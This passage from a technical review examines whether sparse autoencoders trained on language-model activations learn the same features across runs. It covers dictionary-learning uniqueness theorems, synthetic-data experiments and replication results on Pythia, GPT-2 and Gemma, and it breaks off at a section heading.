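Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the spark condition is sufficient for uniqueness if the data are rich enough. They showed that there is a set of k·C(m, k)² codes, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of m, that works for every dictionary D meeting the spark condition. If we apply D to those codes, any dictionary of the same width that reproduces the results exactly with k-sparse codes must equal D, apart from the order and scale of its columns. This holds even if the second dictionary doesn't meet the spark condition,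 and regardless of which algorithm found it.

The proof compares subspaces first, then single columns. Let S be a combination of k latents in the true dictionary, and suppose the data contain k·C(m, k) activations that use exactly this combination. A rival dictionary has only C(m, k) combinations of k latents, so at least k of these activations must share the same combination, S′, in that dictionary. Hillar and Sommer choose the codes so that any k of the activations are linearly independent, so these k span the subspace of S. They also lie in the subspace of S′, which has at most k dimensions, so the two subspaces are equal.

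Once every combination has a counterpart, the overlaps between combinations determine the individual columns. With k = 2, for example, the plane of latents 1 and 2 meets the plane of latents 1 and 3 in a line, the direction of latent 1. The rival dictionary must have a column along the same line.

Even with 16 latents and k = 3, there are 560 combinations, and the theorem requires 3 × 560² = 940,800 codes. Hillar and Sommer also show that k + 1 random codes for each combination are enough with probability one if the dictionary is fixed in advance, and Garfinkle and Hillar later reduce the number for specially constructed codes. The last column below applies the same formulas to an SAE with 4,096 latents and k = 40, the size that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia 160M.

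| Result | Codes that suffice | Width 16, k = 3 | Width 4,096, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, constructed codes | k·C(m, k)² | 940,800 | about 10¹⁹⁵ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, constructed codes | m(k − 1)·C(m, k) + m | 17,936 | about 10¹⁰² |
| Hillar and Sommer, random codes | (k + 1)·C(m, k) | 2,240 | about 10⁹⁸ |

Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million tokens. These formulas give sufficient sample sizes, but nobody knows how many codes are necessary. Garfinkle and Hillar list this as a basic open problem.

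They show that the data need not contain every combination. It is enough that each latent occurs in the same number of combinations and is the only latent shared by all the combinations it occurs in. For example, 16 latents can be arranged in a 4 × 4 grid, with the four rows and four columns as the combinations. Each latent is then the only one shared by its row and its column, so eight combinations suffice instead of all 1,820. Each of the eight still needs more than 5,460 examples, because in another dictionary those examples could be spread over any of its own 1,820 combinations.

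Unlimited data would remove the sampling problem but not the need for the spark condition. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) prove that when the full distribution of activations is known and the codes cover all k-sparse vectors, dictionaries with a spark above 2k are unique up to order and scale. They note that the usual SAE, which does not restrict its dictionary in this way, lacks this guarantee.

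### An ideal TopK SAE

Song and colleagues used Hillar and Sommer's theorem to explain why TopK SAEs might agree across seeds. They list three conditions that together would guarantee agreement. First, the SAE must use at most k latents per input, which TopK enforces. Second, it must reconstruct the data with no error, and the data must include the codes the theorem requires. Third, it must have what they call the round-trip property, which means that decoding any k-sparse code and encoding the result returns the original code.

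The round-trip property implies the spark condition. Suppose two k-sparse codes z and z′ decode to the same activation. The encoder returns only one code for that activation, and by the round-trip property that code equals both z and z′, so z = z′.

Song and colleagues derive the round-trip property from zero error and reachability, the assumption that every k-sparse code is the encoder's output for some training input. No finite dataset can satisfy this assumption, since there are infinitely many such codes. They acknowledge that nobody can verify reachability in practice and suggest using diverse training data to approximate it.

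A more serious difficulty is that the encoder has a single row for each latent, whichever other latents are active. In the earlier example of three decoder vectors in a plane, two latents are active at a time. When latents 1 and 2 are active, the encoder row for latent 1 must be perpendicular to the second decoder vector, so that latent 2 does not affect its output. When latents 1 and 3 are active, it must be perpendicular to the third for the same reason. Only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and a row of zeros cannot detect latent 1.

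The same happens in any number of dimensions if k is at least 2. Each encoder row must have an inner product of 1 with its own decoder vector and 0 with every other, because any two latents occur together in some k-sparse code. In matrix form, ED must be the m × m identity matrix, which is impossible if m is larger than the dimension n. An overcomplete SAE with this encoder therefore cannot have the exact round-trip property. Song and colleagues ask for only an approximate round trip in practice, but their proof covers only the exact case, and only for TopK, since SAEs with an L1 penalty or gates use a varying number of latents per input.

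The preprint *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) stated that TopK SAEs achieve consistent features by satisfying the theorem's conditions, and that the training objective directly optimises for them. The 2026 version is more cautious. It states that TopK SAEs "can achieve" consistent features, and treats the high PW-MCC on language models as empirical evidence of approximate consistency, without a formal guarantee.

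The amortization gap is the loss in accuracy from computing codes in one step instead of searching for the best code for each input. Nelson and colleagues measured its effect on agreement between runs by keeping the trained dictionaries and replacing the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one latent at a time and refits the code after each addition. They used SAEs that allow negative activations, on artificial data built from random directions. The active latents of two runs had an IoU of 0.487 with the SAEs' own encoders and 0.914 with matching pursuit. The dictionaries were nearly the same, and the encoders caused most of the disagreement.

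On Pythia 160M, the search made agreement slightly worse. For TopK SAEs, the IoU fell from 0.398 to 0.350. A better search can find the same code in both runs only if the dictionaries determine a unique code, so simple encoders can't fully explain the disagreement on real activations.

### Allowing for reconstruction error

Garfinkle and Hillar extended the uniqueness theorem to dictionaries that leave some error, as real SAEs always do. If a second dictionary reproduces every activation to within a small distance ε, then after reordering and rescaling, each of its columns lies within a constant times ε of a true column. A learned dictionary that is too wide still contains some of the true columns. In the 4 × 4 grid, a dictionary with 20 columns instead of 16 is sure to contain at least 12 of them, given enough data. A dictionary that is too narrow cannot reach such a small error, so the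 theorem does not cover an SAE with fewer latents than the model has features.

The guarantee also disappears if ε is too large. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and never occur together, each with strength 1. A single latent halfway between them reconstructs each with an error of 0.71, which leaves a second latent unused. If the permitted error is that large, the merged dictionary is as acceptable as the correct one.

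How large an error is tolerable depends on how close the dictionary comes to violating the spark condition. The restricted isometry property, from the theory of recovering signals from few measurements, makes this precise. A dictionary with columns of length one has the property at level δ if every k-sparse code satisfies

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Decoding then roughly preserves a code's length. Perpendicular columns give δ = 0, and two columns with a cosine of c make δ at least |c|. If the property holds for 2k-sparse codes with δ below 1, no nonzero 2k-sparse code decodes to zero, so the spark condition holds as well. Moreover, if two k-sparse codes z and z′ both reconstruct an activation to within ε, their decoded versions are at most 2ε apart, and so

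‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ)

With δ = 0.5 the codes can differ by at most 2.8ε, but with δ = 0.99 they can differ by 20ε.

Testing every combination is infeasible here, as it was for the spark, so Nelson and colleagues require the inequality only for combinations that occur. For any two inputs, they pool the latents active on either one, and the inequality must hold for every code that uses only these latents. They call this the approximate restricted isometry property. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example in which such a restriction makes sense. Their dictionary consists of five perpendicular directions e₁ to e₅ and a sixth column v = e₁ + e₃ + e₅. It violates the spark condition for k = 2 because v − e₁ = e₃ + e₅. But it is still recoverable from the data if only neighbouring columns occur together (e₁ with e₂, e₂ with e₃ and so on, ending with v and e₁).

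Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs are nearly the same if both have this property and both have a small enough error on essentially all inputs. They also make two assumptions about the codes:

- For each latent, there are two observed combinations that share that latent and no other. Two latents that always occur together would fail this test, and any two directions in their common plane could replace them.
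- Within each observed combination, the activations of the latents vary in k independent ways.

Each decoder vector then has a partner in the other SAE, up to sign, at a distance of at most

2(1 + 2/α) · 2√k ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)), where α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

and ζ measures how varied the codes are. The codes satisfy a similar bound, and both bounds shrink to zero with ε. The proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's: it matches whole combinations between the two SAEs, then finds single latents where combinations intersect. After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues checked the main argument in the proof language Lean, with the help of an AI model. They discovered that their original assumption about variety was too weak, because the varied codes must also share a combination in the second SAE. They replaced the assumption and repaired the proof.

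The theorem applies only to errors far smaller than those of trained SAEs. Its condition on ε is

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2))

Since ζ cannot exceed the length of a typical code, the right-hand side is at most about 1/(24√k) of the length of the longest activation, even if the decoder vectors are perpendicular. For k = 40, that is 0.7%. Nelson and colleagues' TopK SAEs for Pythia 160M had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations of length one, so a typical error was about 41% of the activation's length. Because this is far above 0.7%, the theorem guarantees nothing about these SAEs, though it does show what would help.

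### One dictionary with two sets of codes

To prove that SAEs with identical dictionaries can produce different codes, Nelson and colleagues construct a dictionary for which every encoder has a rival that reconstructs the data equally well with different active latents. They call this result an impossibility theorem. A version with k = 2 has four decoder vectors in a plane:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (2, 1)/√5, d₄ = (1, 2)/√5

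The point (1, 1) equals both d₁ + d₂ and 0.745d₃ + 0.745d₄. Both codes use two latents with positive activations and reconstruct the point exactly, so reconstruction error is no basis for choosing between them.

The theorem proves only that a dictionary with this defect exists, whereas the paper's abstract presents the theory as showing that SAEs are highly unstable and that separate runs are likely to differ. In the general construction, all the decoder vectors lie in one k-dimensional subspace. With k = 40, a trained SAE like that could reconstruct only a 40-dimensional slice of a 768-dimensional space. Trained dictionaries may well have milder forms of the problem in small groups of latents, but researchers have to measure whether they do.

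### Where trained SAEs depart from the assumptions

Nelson and colleagues measured how close their dictionaries were to the ideal. For each set of 80 latents likely to interact, they summed each latent's squared cosines with the other 79, then averaged these sums over the set. Random directions in 768 dimensions would score 79/768, or about 0.10. Their TopK SAEs scored 0.183 on Pythia 160M and 0.163 on the image model DINOv2, so latents that are active together are somewhat more aligned than random directions.

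However, the average score can stay low even if a few pairs of vectors are nearly opposite or nearly parallel. Nelson and colleagues cite earlier work that often found nearly opposite decoder vectors in trained SAEs. This happens because most SAEs allow only positive activations, so they need two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Two exactly opposite vectors are linearly dependent, so the spark falls to 2 and the condition fails for every k. One such pair among 80 latents would raise the average score by only 0.025, but it would push δ to 1 and make the bounds above useless. The theorems may be too strict here because they allow codes to take either sign, and there are fewer ways to confuse the two latents when activations can only be positive. Nearly parallel vectors would cause the same problem, but Lim and colleagues found very few of those in their SAEs.

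A model's activations also may not be sparse sums of fixed directions. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study networks trained to predict labels that depend on hidden sparse variables. If the network's representation has at least as many dimensions as the labels require, the part used for prediction is a linear function of those variables. If the way the labels depend on the variables also meets the spark condition, the representation meets it too, and sparse coding can recover the variables. If the representation has too few dimensions, the best one is generally nonlinear, in which case no dictionary of fixed directions describes it exactly. The result does not show which case applies to a given language model.

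Even if the data met every condition, training might not find the dictionary that the theorems describe. The theorems concern dictionaries that reach a very low error, and Wang and colleagues note that finding the best sparse dictionary is NP-hard. The SAE loss is non-convex, so gradient descent can settle in a local optimum, where no small change lowers the loss even though a better solution exists elsewhere.

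A case with three features shows how this can make runs disagree. Suppose an SAE with three latents and k = 1 is trained on features that have pairwise cosines of 0.3 and each occur alone with strength 1. The correct dictionary has one latent per feature and no error. But a run may end with one latent halfway between features 1 and 2 and the other two both aligned with feature 3. The mean squared error is then 0.233, and no small movement of any decoder vector reduces it. Another seed may merge features 2 and 3 instead. The two dictionaries differ even though the data uniquely determine the correct one.

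Low overlap between runs, such as the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found on Llama 3 8B, shows that at least one of the theorems' conditions fails. The failure may lie in the activations, the SAE's design or the training, so low overlap does not show that the model lacks a unique set of features. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation caused most of the disagreement that remained in their improved SAEs. Researchers can test these causes separately on artificial data, where the true dictionary is known.

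## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

Researchers make artificial activations by choosing a list of feature directions and adding a few of them together for each activation. After training SAEs on these activations, they can measure recovery (how close a learned dictionary is to the true one) separately from agreement between runs. On a real model they can measure only agreement, because the true dictionary is unknown.

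Song and colleagues measure agreement between two learned dictionaries with PW-MCC. They measure recovery with the same formula, but replace one of the learned dictionaries with the true one. If the dictionaries differ in width, the formula averages over as many pairs as the narrower one has columns.

If SAEs from different runs each have exactly one latent per feature and recover the features well, their latents must also agree. Two latents that each have a cosine of 0.97 with the same feature lie about 14 degrees from it, so they are at most about 28 degrees apart and their cosine is at least 0.88. But runs can also agree without recovering the features. If two perpendicular features always occur together at equal strength, every run may learn one latent halfway between them. The runs would then agree perfectly, although the latent's cosine with either feature is only 0.71.

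### One latent for every feature

Song and colleagues' simplest test uses 16 random feature directions in 8 dimensions. Each of 50,000 activations is a sum of three features with random Gaussian weights, which can be positive or negative. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had used the same sizes to study SAE encoders. Song and colleagues gave their SAEs 16 latents and set k to 3, the true number of active features. TopK SAEs reached a recovery of 0.97, while a standard SAE, with ReLU and an L1 penalty, peaked at 0.72 during training and ended at 0.63. For both types, agreement across five seeds followed recovery during training and ended close to it.

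The standard SAE's score of 0.63 is close to chance, so the SAE learned little about the true features. With only eight dimensions, two unrelated sets of 16 random directions score about 0.6 after Hungarian matching when signs are ignored.

Song and colleagues read the result as support for their uniqueness argument, which covers only TopK. But the standard SAE is also at a disadvantage because its activations cannot be negative. It would need 32 latents to cover both signs of every feature, and it has 16. The proof for TopK uses an encoder that keeps the k values of largest magnitude and their signs. If the TopK SAEs in the experiment also kept signs, some of the gap between 0.97 and 0.63 comes from this difference.

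Song and colleagues also varied k while keeping the true number of active features at 8. Recovery peaked at k = 8, fell steeply below it and declined gently above it, so they advise setting k to about 1.2 to 1.5 times the suspected number of active features. However, this test had 40 features in 8 dimensions, where any eight independent directions can reproduce every activation exactly. Almost any dictionary would therefore fit the data at k = 8, and the uniqueness theorems do not apply. The test is weak support for advice about language models, where k is usually far smaller than the number of dimensions.

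### Too many or too few latents

Nobody knows how many features a real model has, so an SAE's width will rarely match. Song and colleagues tested mismatches in both directions, with eight features active at a time:

| Features | Latents | Recovery | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With twice as many latents as features, the SAEs found nearly all the features but agreed much less across runs. Song and colleagues attribute this to selection ambiguity, meaning that several latents match the same feature about equally well and different runs end up with different ones. When they ranked a run's latents by similarity to the true features, the similarity stayed high well past the 80th latent, which means that many of the surplus latents were near-copies.

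Duplicate latents can lower the agreement score even when two runs learn the same features. Suppose there are two perpendicular features and four latents per run. One run learns three copies of feature 1 and one of feature 2, and another run does the reverse. Both have perfect recovery. Hungarian matching pairs one copy of each feature exactly, but it must then pair the first run's two spare copies of feature 1 with the second run's two spare copies of feature 2, so agreement is only 0.5. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, the overlap would be 100%.

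The table's two columns also average over different latents. Recovery averages over only the 80 latents that best match the true features, while agreement averages over all 160, including any surplus latents that match none of them.

With one latent for every ten features, an SAE has to leave out or merge some features, and runs differ in which ones. The scores in the second row are less impressive than they look because random dictionaries would also score fairly high. In a version with 20-dimensional activations, recovery was 0.742 and agreement was 0.621. By comparison, a random direction in 20 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.67 with the nearest of 800 random features, and two random dictionaries of 80 latents would have an agreement of just over 0.5.

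### Common and rare features

In the experiments so far, every feature was equally common. In language, a few words and concepts are very frequent and most are rare. Their frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, where the item of rank r has a frequency proportional to 1/r. Song and colleagues imitated this by dividing 800 features into ten ranked groups of 80. To make an activation, they picked a group, with lower-ranked groups less likely to be picked, and then picked eight features from that group.

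They trained SAEs with 80 latents and counted how many each group received. The number was roughly proportional to

pᵢ^β, with β ≈ 1.34

where pᵢ is the probability of group i. With β = 1, latents would go to groups in proportion to their frequency. An exponent above 1 means that common groups get more than their share. Under Zipf's law the most common group occurs ten times as often as the rarest, but by this formula it gets 22 times as many latents, about 36 against fewer than 2. Recovery was correspondingly better for common groups. The exponent varied between 1.26 and 1.46 as Song and colleagues changed how quickly frequency fell with rank.

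They infer that a single dictionary can have too many latents for some features and too few for others, so agreement should depend on frequency. In the ten-group model, even the most common group has too few latents, 36 for 80 features. To cover a wider range, they built a model with 400,000 features in 50,000 groups of eight. SAEs with 1,000 latents agreed more on latents that fired often. This trend was weak with 80 or 160 latents and strong with 10,000.

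Two details of this larger model make the trend hard to interpret. First, training used 100,000 examples, and at the stated frequencies about four fifths of the groups would each be expected to appear less than once. The features in these groups were inconsistent partly because the SAEs had hardly any data on them. Second, eight features are active at a time and each group has exactly eight, so a group's features always occur together. If their weights are Gaussian, as in the simpler tests, the activations determine the eight-dimensional subspace that a group spans but not its individual feature directions. The high agreement on common groups may then arise because many latents share so few dimensions. If the exponent of 1.34 held here too, the most common group would have more than 60 latents, and two sets of that many random directions in eight dimensions would agree at about 0.75.

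*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) provides better evidence that rare features are harder to learn. Its synthetic data had 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 16, TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the features and three other types recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Each SAE had one latent per feature, so a shortage of latents cannot explain the result. The SAEs still explained 71% of the variance, so explained variance was a poor indicator of how many features they had missed.

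### Why a larger test gave a much lower score

Nelson and colleagues ran a test at a more realistic size, with 4,096 features in 768 dimensions and no noise. Their SAEs had the correct width (4,096 latents) and sparsity (k = 40), as in Song and colleagues' first test, but two TopK runs had a PW-MCC of only 0.606. On a typical input, only about 8 of the 40 active latents in one run had their partners active in the other. Drawing the features from clusters of related directions instead of independently gave a similar score, 0.633.

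Size alone does not explain the low score. When Korznikov and colleagues made all their features equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them, although that test had 32 features per dimension, compared with about five in Nelson and colleagues' test.

| Test | Features | Dimensions | Active features | Weights | TopK result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 16 | 8 | 3 | either sign | recovery 0.97 |
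| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 on average | positive | 99.9% recovered |
| Nelson and colleagues | 4,096 | 768 | 40 | either sign | agreement 0.606 |

The more likely explanation is the sign of the weights. Nelson and colleagues drew a Gaussian weight for every feature and kept the 40 largest in magnitude, so each active feature had either a large positive or a large negative weight. Their baseline TopK SAE allowed only positive activations, so it would need 8,192 latents to represent both signs of every feature, but it had 4,096. When they let the latents take negative values and changed nothing else, agreement rose to 0.935.

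A rough calculation supports this. Suppose each run learns a random half of the 8,192 signed directions perfectly. For a given feature, a run then has zero, one or two latents with probabilities of about 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. PW-MCC counts opposite directions as matches, so 62.5% of latents would have an exact partner in the other run. The rest would match only at chance level, bringing the average to about 0.67. The measured 0.606 is a little lower, as expected with imperfect learning.

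Song and colleagues' weights could also be positive or negative, so their result of 0.97 fits this explanation only if their TopK SAEs allowed negative activations, as the encoder in their proof does.

### Features confined to a plane

The features in these tests mostly pointed in unrelated directions. Gerasimov and colleagues examined what happens when some features share a small subspace. They placed 80 features in generic directions in 32 dimensions and confined another 20 to a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features, each with weight 1, so neither sign nor strength varied.

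The latents for the generic features reappeared in nearly every run and were almost identical to the true directions. Those matched to the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and were poor matches for the true directions. Together, though, they spanned similar subspaces across runs, more similar than expected by chance. The same difference between the two groups appeared with other values of k and other subspace dimensions.

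Gerasimov and colleagues attribute this to basis ambiguity, meaning that many different sets of latents can describe the same plane. They built the model to explain a pattern in GPT-2, where latents that seldom recur across runs still occupy similar subspaces.

Rotation within the plane cannot fully explain the reappearance probability of 0.25. If each run placed 20 latents in the plane, spread around the circle, neighbours would be 18 degrees apart on average. Almost every latent would then have a match above 0.7 in another run, and the reappearance probability would be close to 1. Most of these latents must therefore point partly out of the plane, perhaps because they mix in generic features.

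The data still contained the individual directions. Gerasimov and colleagues took activations on which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted everything else the SAE had reconstructed, and clustered the remainders. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the original latents were. This works because every active feature has a weight of 1, so the remainders gather around the true directions. However, the method requires knowing the number of confined features in advance, and putting the centres back into the SAE and retraining its encoder did not improve reconstruction.

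### What carries over to real activations

Scores on synthetic data do not carry over to language models. The TopK SAEs of Nelson and colleagues agreed more on Pythia 160M (0.813) than on the synthetic data (0.606), possibly because fewer of a language model's features take both signs. One of their modified SAEs scored 0.999 on synthetic data but 0.797 on Pythia. Rankings of SAE types can also change. In the equal-frequency test by Korznikov and colleagues, TopK found nearly all of the 3,200 features, while BatchTopK found 3. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two types had almost the same share of stable latents, 52.2% and 52.3%.

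More realistic synthetic data may narrow this gap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) consider most earlier tests too small and unrealistic to compare SAE designs. Their benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features differ in frequency, some tend to occur together, and some form hierarchies, so that "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. The benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in language models. For example, one type of SAE reconstructs activations relatively poorly but has better latents. No type they tested recovered the features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower-bound test, since an SAE that fails when features are fixed directions is unlikely to work on a language model, where they may not be. Passing it would not show that a language model's features are fixed directions.

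The most useful result to carry over to real models would be the relation between agreement and recovery, because researchers could then estimate recovery from agreement. Song and colleagues propose PW-MCC as a practical lower bound on recovery, and their tests were consistent with this. But features that always occur together can produce high agreement on the wrong directions, and real features often occur together. Low agreement doesn't always mean poor recovery either, although Nelson and colleagues argue that it must. An SAE with too many latents can have low agreement and still recover the features well, as in the test where agreement was 0.77 and recovery 0.95. For a real model, a score of 0.77 could come from an SAE that has more latents than it needs and has found almost every feature, or from one that is far too narrow and has missed most of them.

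## Replication on real models when only the seed changes

The simplest test on a real model is to train an SAE again with new initial weights and leave everything else unchanged.

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, changing only the seed between runs. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and learned to reconstruct the output of the model's sixth MLP on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's training dataset. Two runs shared 42% of their latents under a strict rule that both the encoder and decoder vectors must match, leaving about 19,000 latents in each dictionary without a counterpart in the other.

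They also trained SAEs on GPT-2, SmolLM (a family of small open models) and Llama 3 8B, using a different text collection for each model. Overlap was much lower on Llama, the largest of these models, where two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared only 30% of them.

### Nine runs instead of two

A latent with no match in one other run might still turn up in most runs. To check, Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia 160M and compared all 36 pairs. About 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight, down from 58% with a single comparison.

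Chance alone cannot explain why 35% of latents had no match in any of the eight other runs. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%, would miss all eight. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how easily they recur. If the other pairs of runs overlapped about as much as the first pair, the 65% of latents with at least one match had one in roughly two thirds of the other runs on average.

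Paulo and Belrose also fitted a curve to the share of unmatched latents as the number of runs grew. A power law that levels off above zero fitted significantly better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some latents would stay unmatched no matter how many runs were added, but nine runs are too few to show it. A latent that recurs in one run out of fifty would be absent from all eight other runs 85% of the time, and would then look the same as a latent that never recurs.

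An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reported a higher overlap for what looks like the same experiment. The model, layer, width and number of tokens were the same, but two runs shared 53% of their latents, compared with 42% in both the January 2025 preprint and the published paper. Adding a third run reduced the share of unmatched latents to 35%, a level the later paper reached only with nine runs. Neither version of the paper explains the change.

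The blog post required a matched pair to have encoder and decoder cosine similarities above 0.7, and the paper also required the encoder and decoder matchings to give each latent the same partner. The added requirement cannot explain a drop of 11 percentage points, because according to EleutherAI the threshold alone excluded over 99% of the latents on which the two matchings disagreed.

Both versions report the same average cosines for latents where the matchings agreed and for latents where they did not. Unless these numbers were carried over from one version to the other, both versions describe the same two SAEs but count differently. The blog post may have applied the threshold to the average of the encoder and decoder cosines, which is the quantity its plots show. A latent with cosines of 0.6 and 0.9 would then pass, but it would fail a rule that requires both to exceed 0.7. This is a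 guess, and 42% is the figure to use because the published rule is explicit.

### How the figures from different studies fit together

Later studies reported numbers that sound much better than 42%. They used different SAEs and counted different things:

| Study | SAEs | What the number measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, MLP output, 32,768 latents | latents whose encoder and decoder both match in one other run | 42% |
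| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, residual stream, 16,384 latents | mean decoder cosine of matched pairs (PW-MCC) | 0.82 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream, 16,384 latents | latents whose decoder matches in one other run, on average | 75% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | the same | latents whose decoder matches in at least 91 of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, residual stream, 8,192 latents | latents whose decoder matches in both of two other runs | 64% |

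The last three rows agree closely. In the 96 GPT-2 runs of Gerasimov and colleagues, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The overall mean was 75%, so the other 38% must have reappeared in about 60% of runs on average. These figures imply that between about 64% and 73% of latents would have a match in both of two other runs. Lim and colleagues' 64% is at the lower end of this range, although they used another model and a narrower dictionary.

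The mean of 0.82 also gives a rough range for the share of pairs above 0.7. Among the matched pairs from two of Song and colleagues' TopK runs, 83% had a cosine similarity above 0.58, so at most 83% can exceed 0.7. For the mean to reach 0.82, at least 54% must exceed 0.7. This range is compatible with the 75% overlap on GPT-2.

The 42% is lower than all of these, partly because encoders had to match too. That requirement can make a large difference, as it did for Jedryszek and Crook's digit-image SAEs. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs were also two to four times as wide as the others in the table. Song and colleagues tried six sparsity settings for each type of SAE and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC, so 0.82 is a best case, while the 42% comes from a setting that wasn't chosen for consistency.

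The two dictionaries with 42% overlap may also have been less alike whatever rule was used. Their average cosine was 0.72 for latents on which the two matchings agreed and much lower for the rest, so the overall average was below 0.72. But this average includes encoder cosines, so it is not directly comparable with 0.82 either.

### Width

Paulo and Belrose found that overlap on Pythia 160M fell as they made the SAEs wider. At 131,000 latents, more than 30% of latents differed even when they ignored the cosines and required only that the encoder and decoder matchings agree on a partner. They could not test wider SAEs because matching two with 131,000 latents each took eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory. They concluded that SAEs seem to diverge rather than converge as they grow.

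Gerasimov and colleagues got a less tidy result. They trained TopK SAEs of three widths on three layers each of GPT-2, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. Each cell below gives the percentage of stable latents, then the percentage of unstable ones:

| Model | Layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 33.9 / 21.9 | 35.6 / 16.1 | 38.7 / 8.8 |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 44.7 / 8.0 | 44.0 / 6.6 | 43.2 / 5.1 |
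| GPT-2 | 10 | 48.4 / 3.1 | 47.0 / 3.5 | 43.3 / 4.0 |
| Pythia 160M | 4 | 42.1 / 13.6 | 55.8 / 10.9 | 63.4 / 4.9 |
| Pythia 160M | 7 | 51.3 / 6.2 | 56.9 / 9.6 | 31.6 / 46.8 |
| Pythia 160M | 10 | 46.1 / 6.4 | 52.7 / 7.7 | 45.6 / 11.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 65.3 / 4.2 | 64.7 / 2.7 | 58.8 / 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 56.3 / 1.3 | 54.8 / 1.2 | 48.2 / 2.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 68.1 / 0.5 | 62.9 / 0.8 | 50.9 / 2.0 |

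From the narrowest to the widest dictionaries, the stable share fell in seven of the nine layers. It rose in the two earliest, layer 4 of GPT-2 and layer 4 of Pythia. The unstable share rose in five layers and fell in four. In layer 7 of both GPT-2 and Gemma, both shares fell, so a larger share of latents was neither stable nor unstable, reappearing in some runs but not others.

Small differences in this table may not be meaningful. For layer 7 of GPT-2 with 16,384 latents, the table lists 44.7% of latents as stable and 8.0% as unstable, whereas the main experiment gave 52.2% and 9.8% for the same layer and width. The jump to 46.8% unstable latents in layer 7 of Pythia is too large to dismiss as this kind of variation. Neither neighbouring layer shows a similar jump, so it may be due to a training failure, such as many latents dying in a dictionary, rather than to width itself.

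So wider dictionaries usually have a smaller share of latents that recur in nearly every run, as Paulo and Belrose's result suggests. But the effect is often only a few percentage points, and in early layers it can reverse. The number of stable latents can rise even when their share falls. In layer 18 of Gemma, the stable share fell from 68% to 51% as the width quadrupled, but the number of stable latents tripled, from about 11,000 to 33,000.

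### The number of active latents

Results for k are more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as k rose, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2. When they raised k from 32 to 80, the stable share fell from 62% to 50% and the unstable share rose from 5% to 12%. Reconstruction improved, with explained variance rising from 0.862 to 0.902. They interpret this to mean that a tighter limit on active latents leaves an SAE less freedom to settle on a different solution.

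The trend cannot continue down to k = 1, because an SAE with too few active latents has to merge features or leave them out. Song and colleagues tested values of k from 20 to 640. On Pythia 160M, TopK SAEs had the highest PW-MCC at k = 20, the lowest value tested, so a lower k might have done better. On Gemma 2 2B, PW-MCC was highest at k = 80 and lower at 20 and 40.

At high k, agreement across seeds can almost disappear. In Lim and colleagues' runs on Pythia 70M, 64% of latents were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128 after 1 billion tokens, but only 3.4% at k = 256. Dead latents and the 0.7 threshold account for only part of this drop.

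Lim and colleagues rule out some causes of the collapse but do not identify one. The model's small size may help explain it. Pythia 70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so k = 256 is half the number of dimensions, the highest value at which the spark condition can hold. The SAEs were hardly sparse at that k, since only about 2,500 latents were still alive and each token activated about a tenth of them. When so many directions are available for each activation, many different dictionaries can reconstruct it well, and the initial weights determine which one the SAE learns. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, 256 active latents would be a much tighter limit, so the collapse is not a reason to avoid k = 256 in every model.

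EleutherAI's blog post considered feature absorption, where a specific latent takes over cases from a more general one, a likely cause of the disagreement, because different runs could absorb different cases with little effect on the loss. Paulo and Belrose later argued against this. Earlier work had found that absorption becomes more common with fewer active latents (lower k), longer training and wider dictionaries. If absorption were the main cause, overlap should fall in all three cases, but it falls only with width. They also found no direct evidence of absorption in their SAEs, though they note that the standard test was mostly used on the residual stream and may miss absorption in MLPs.

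### Layer and model size

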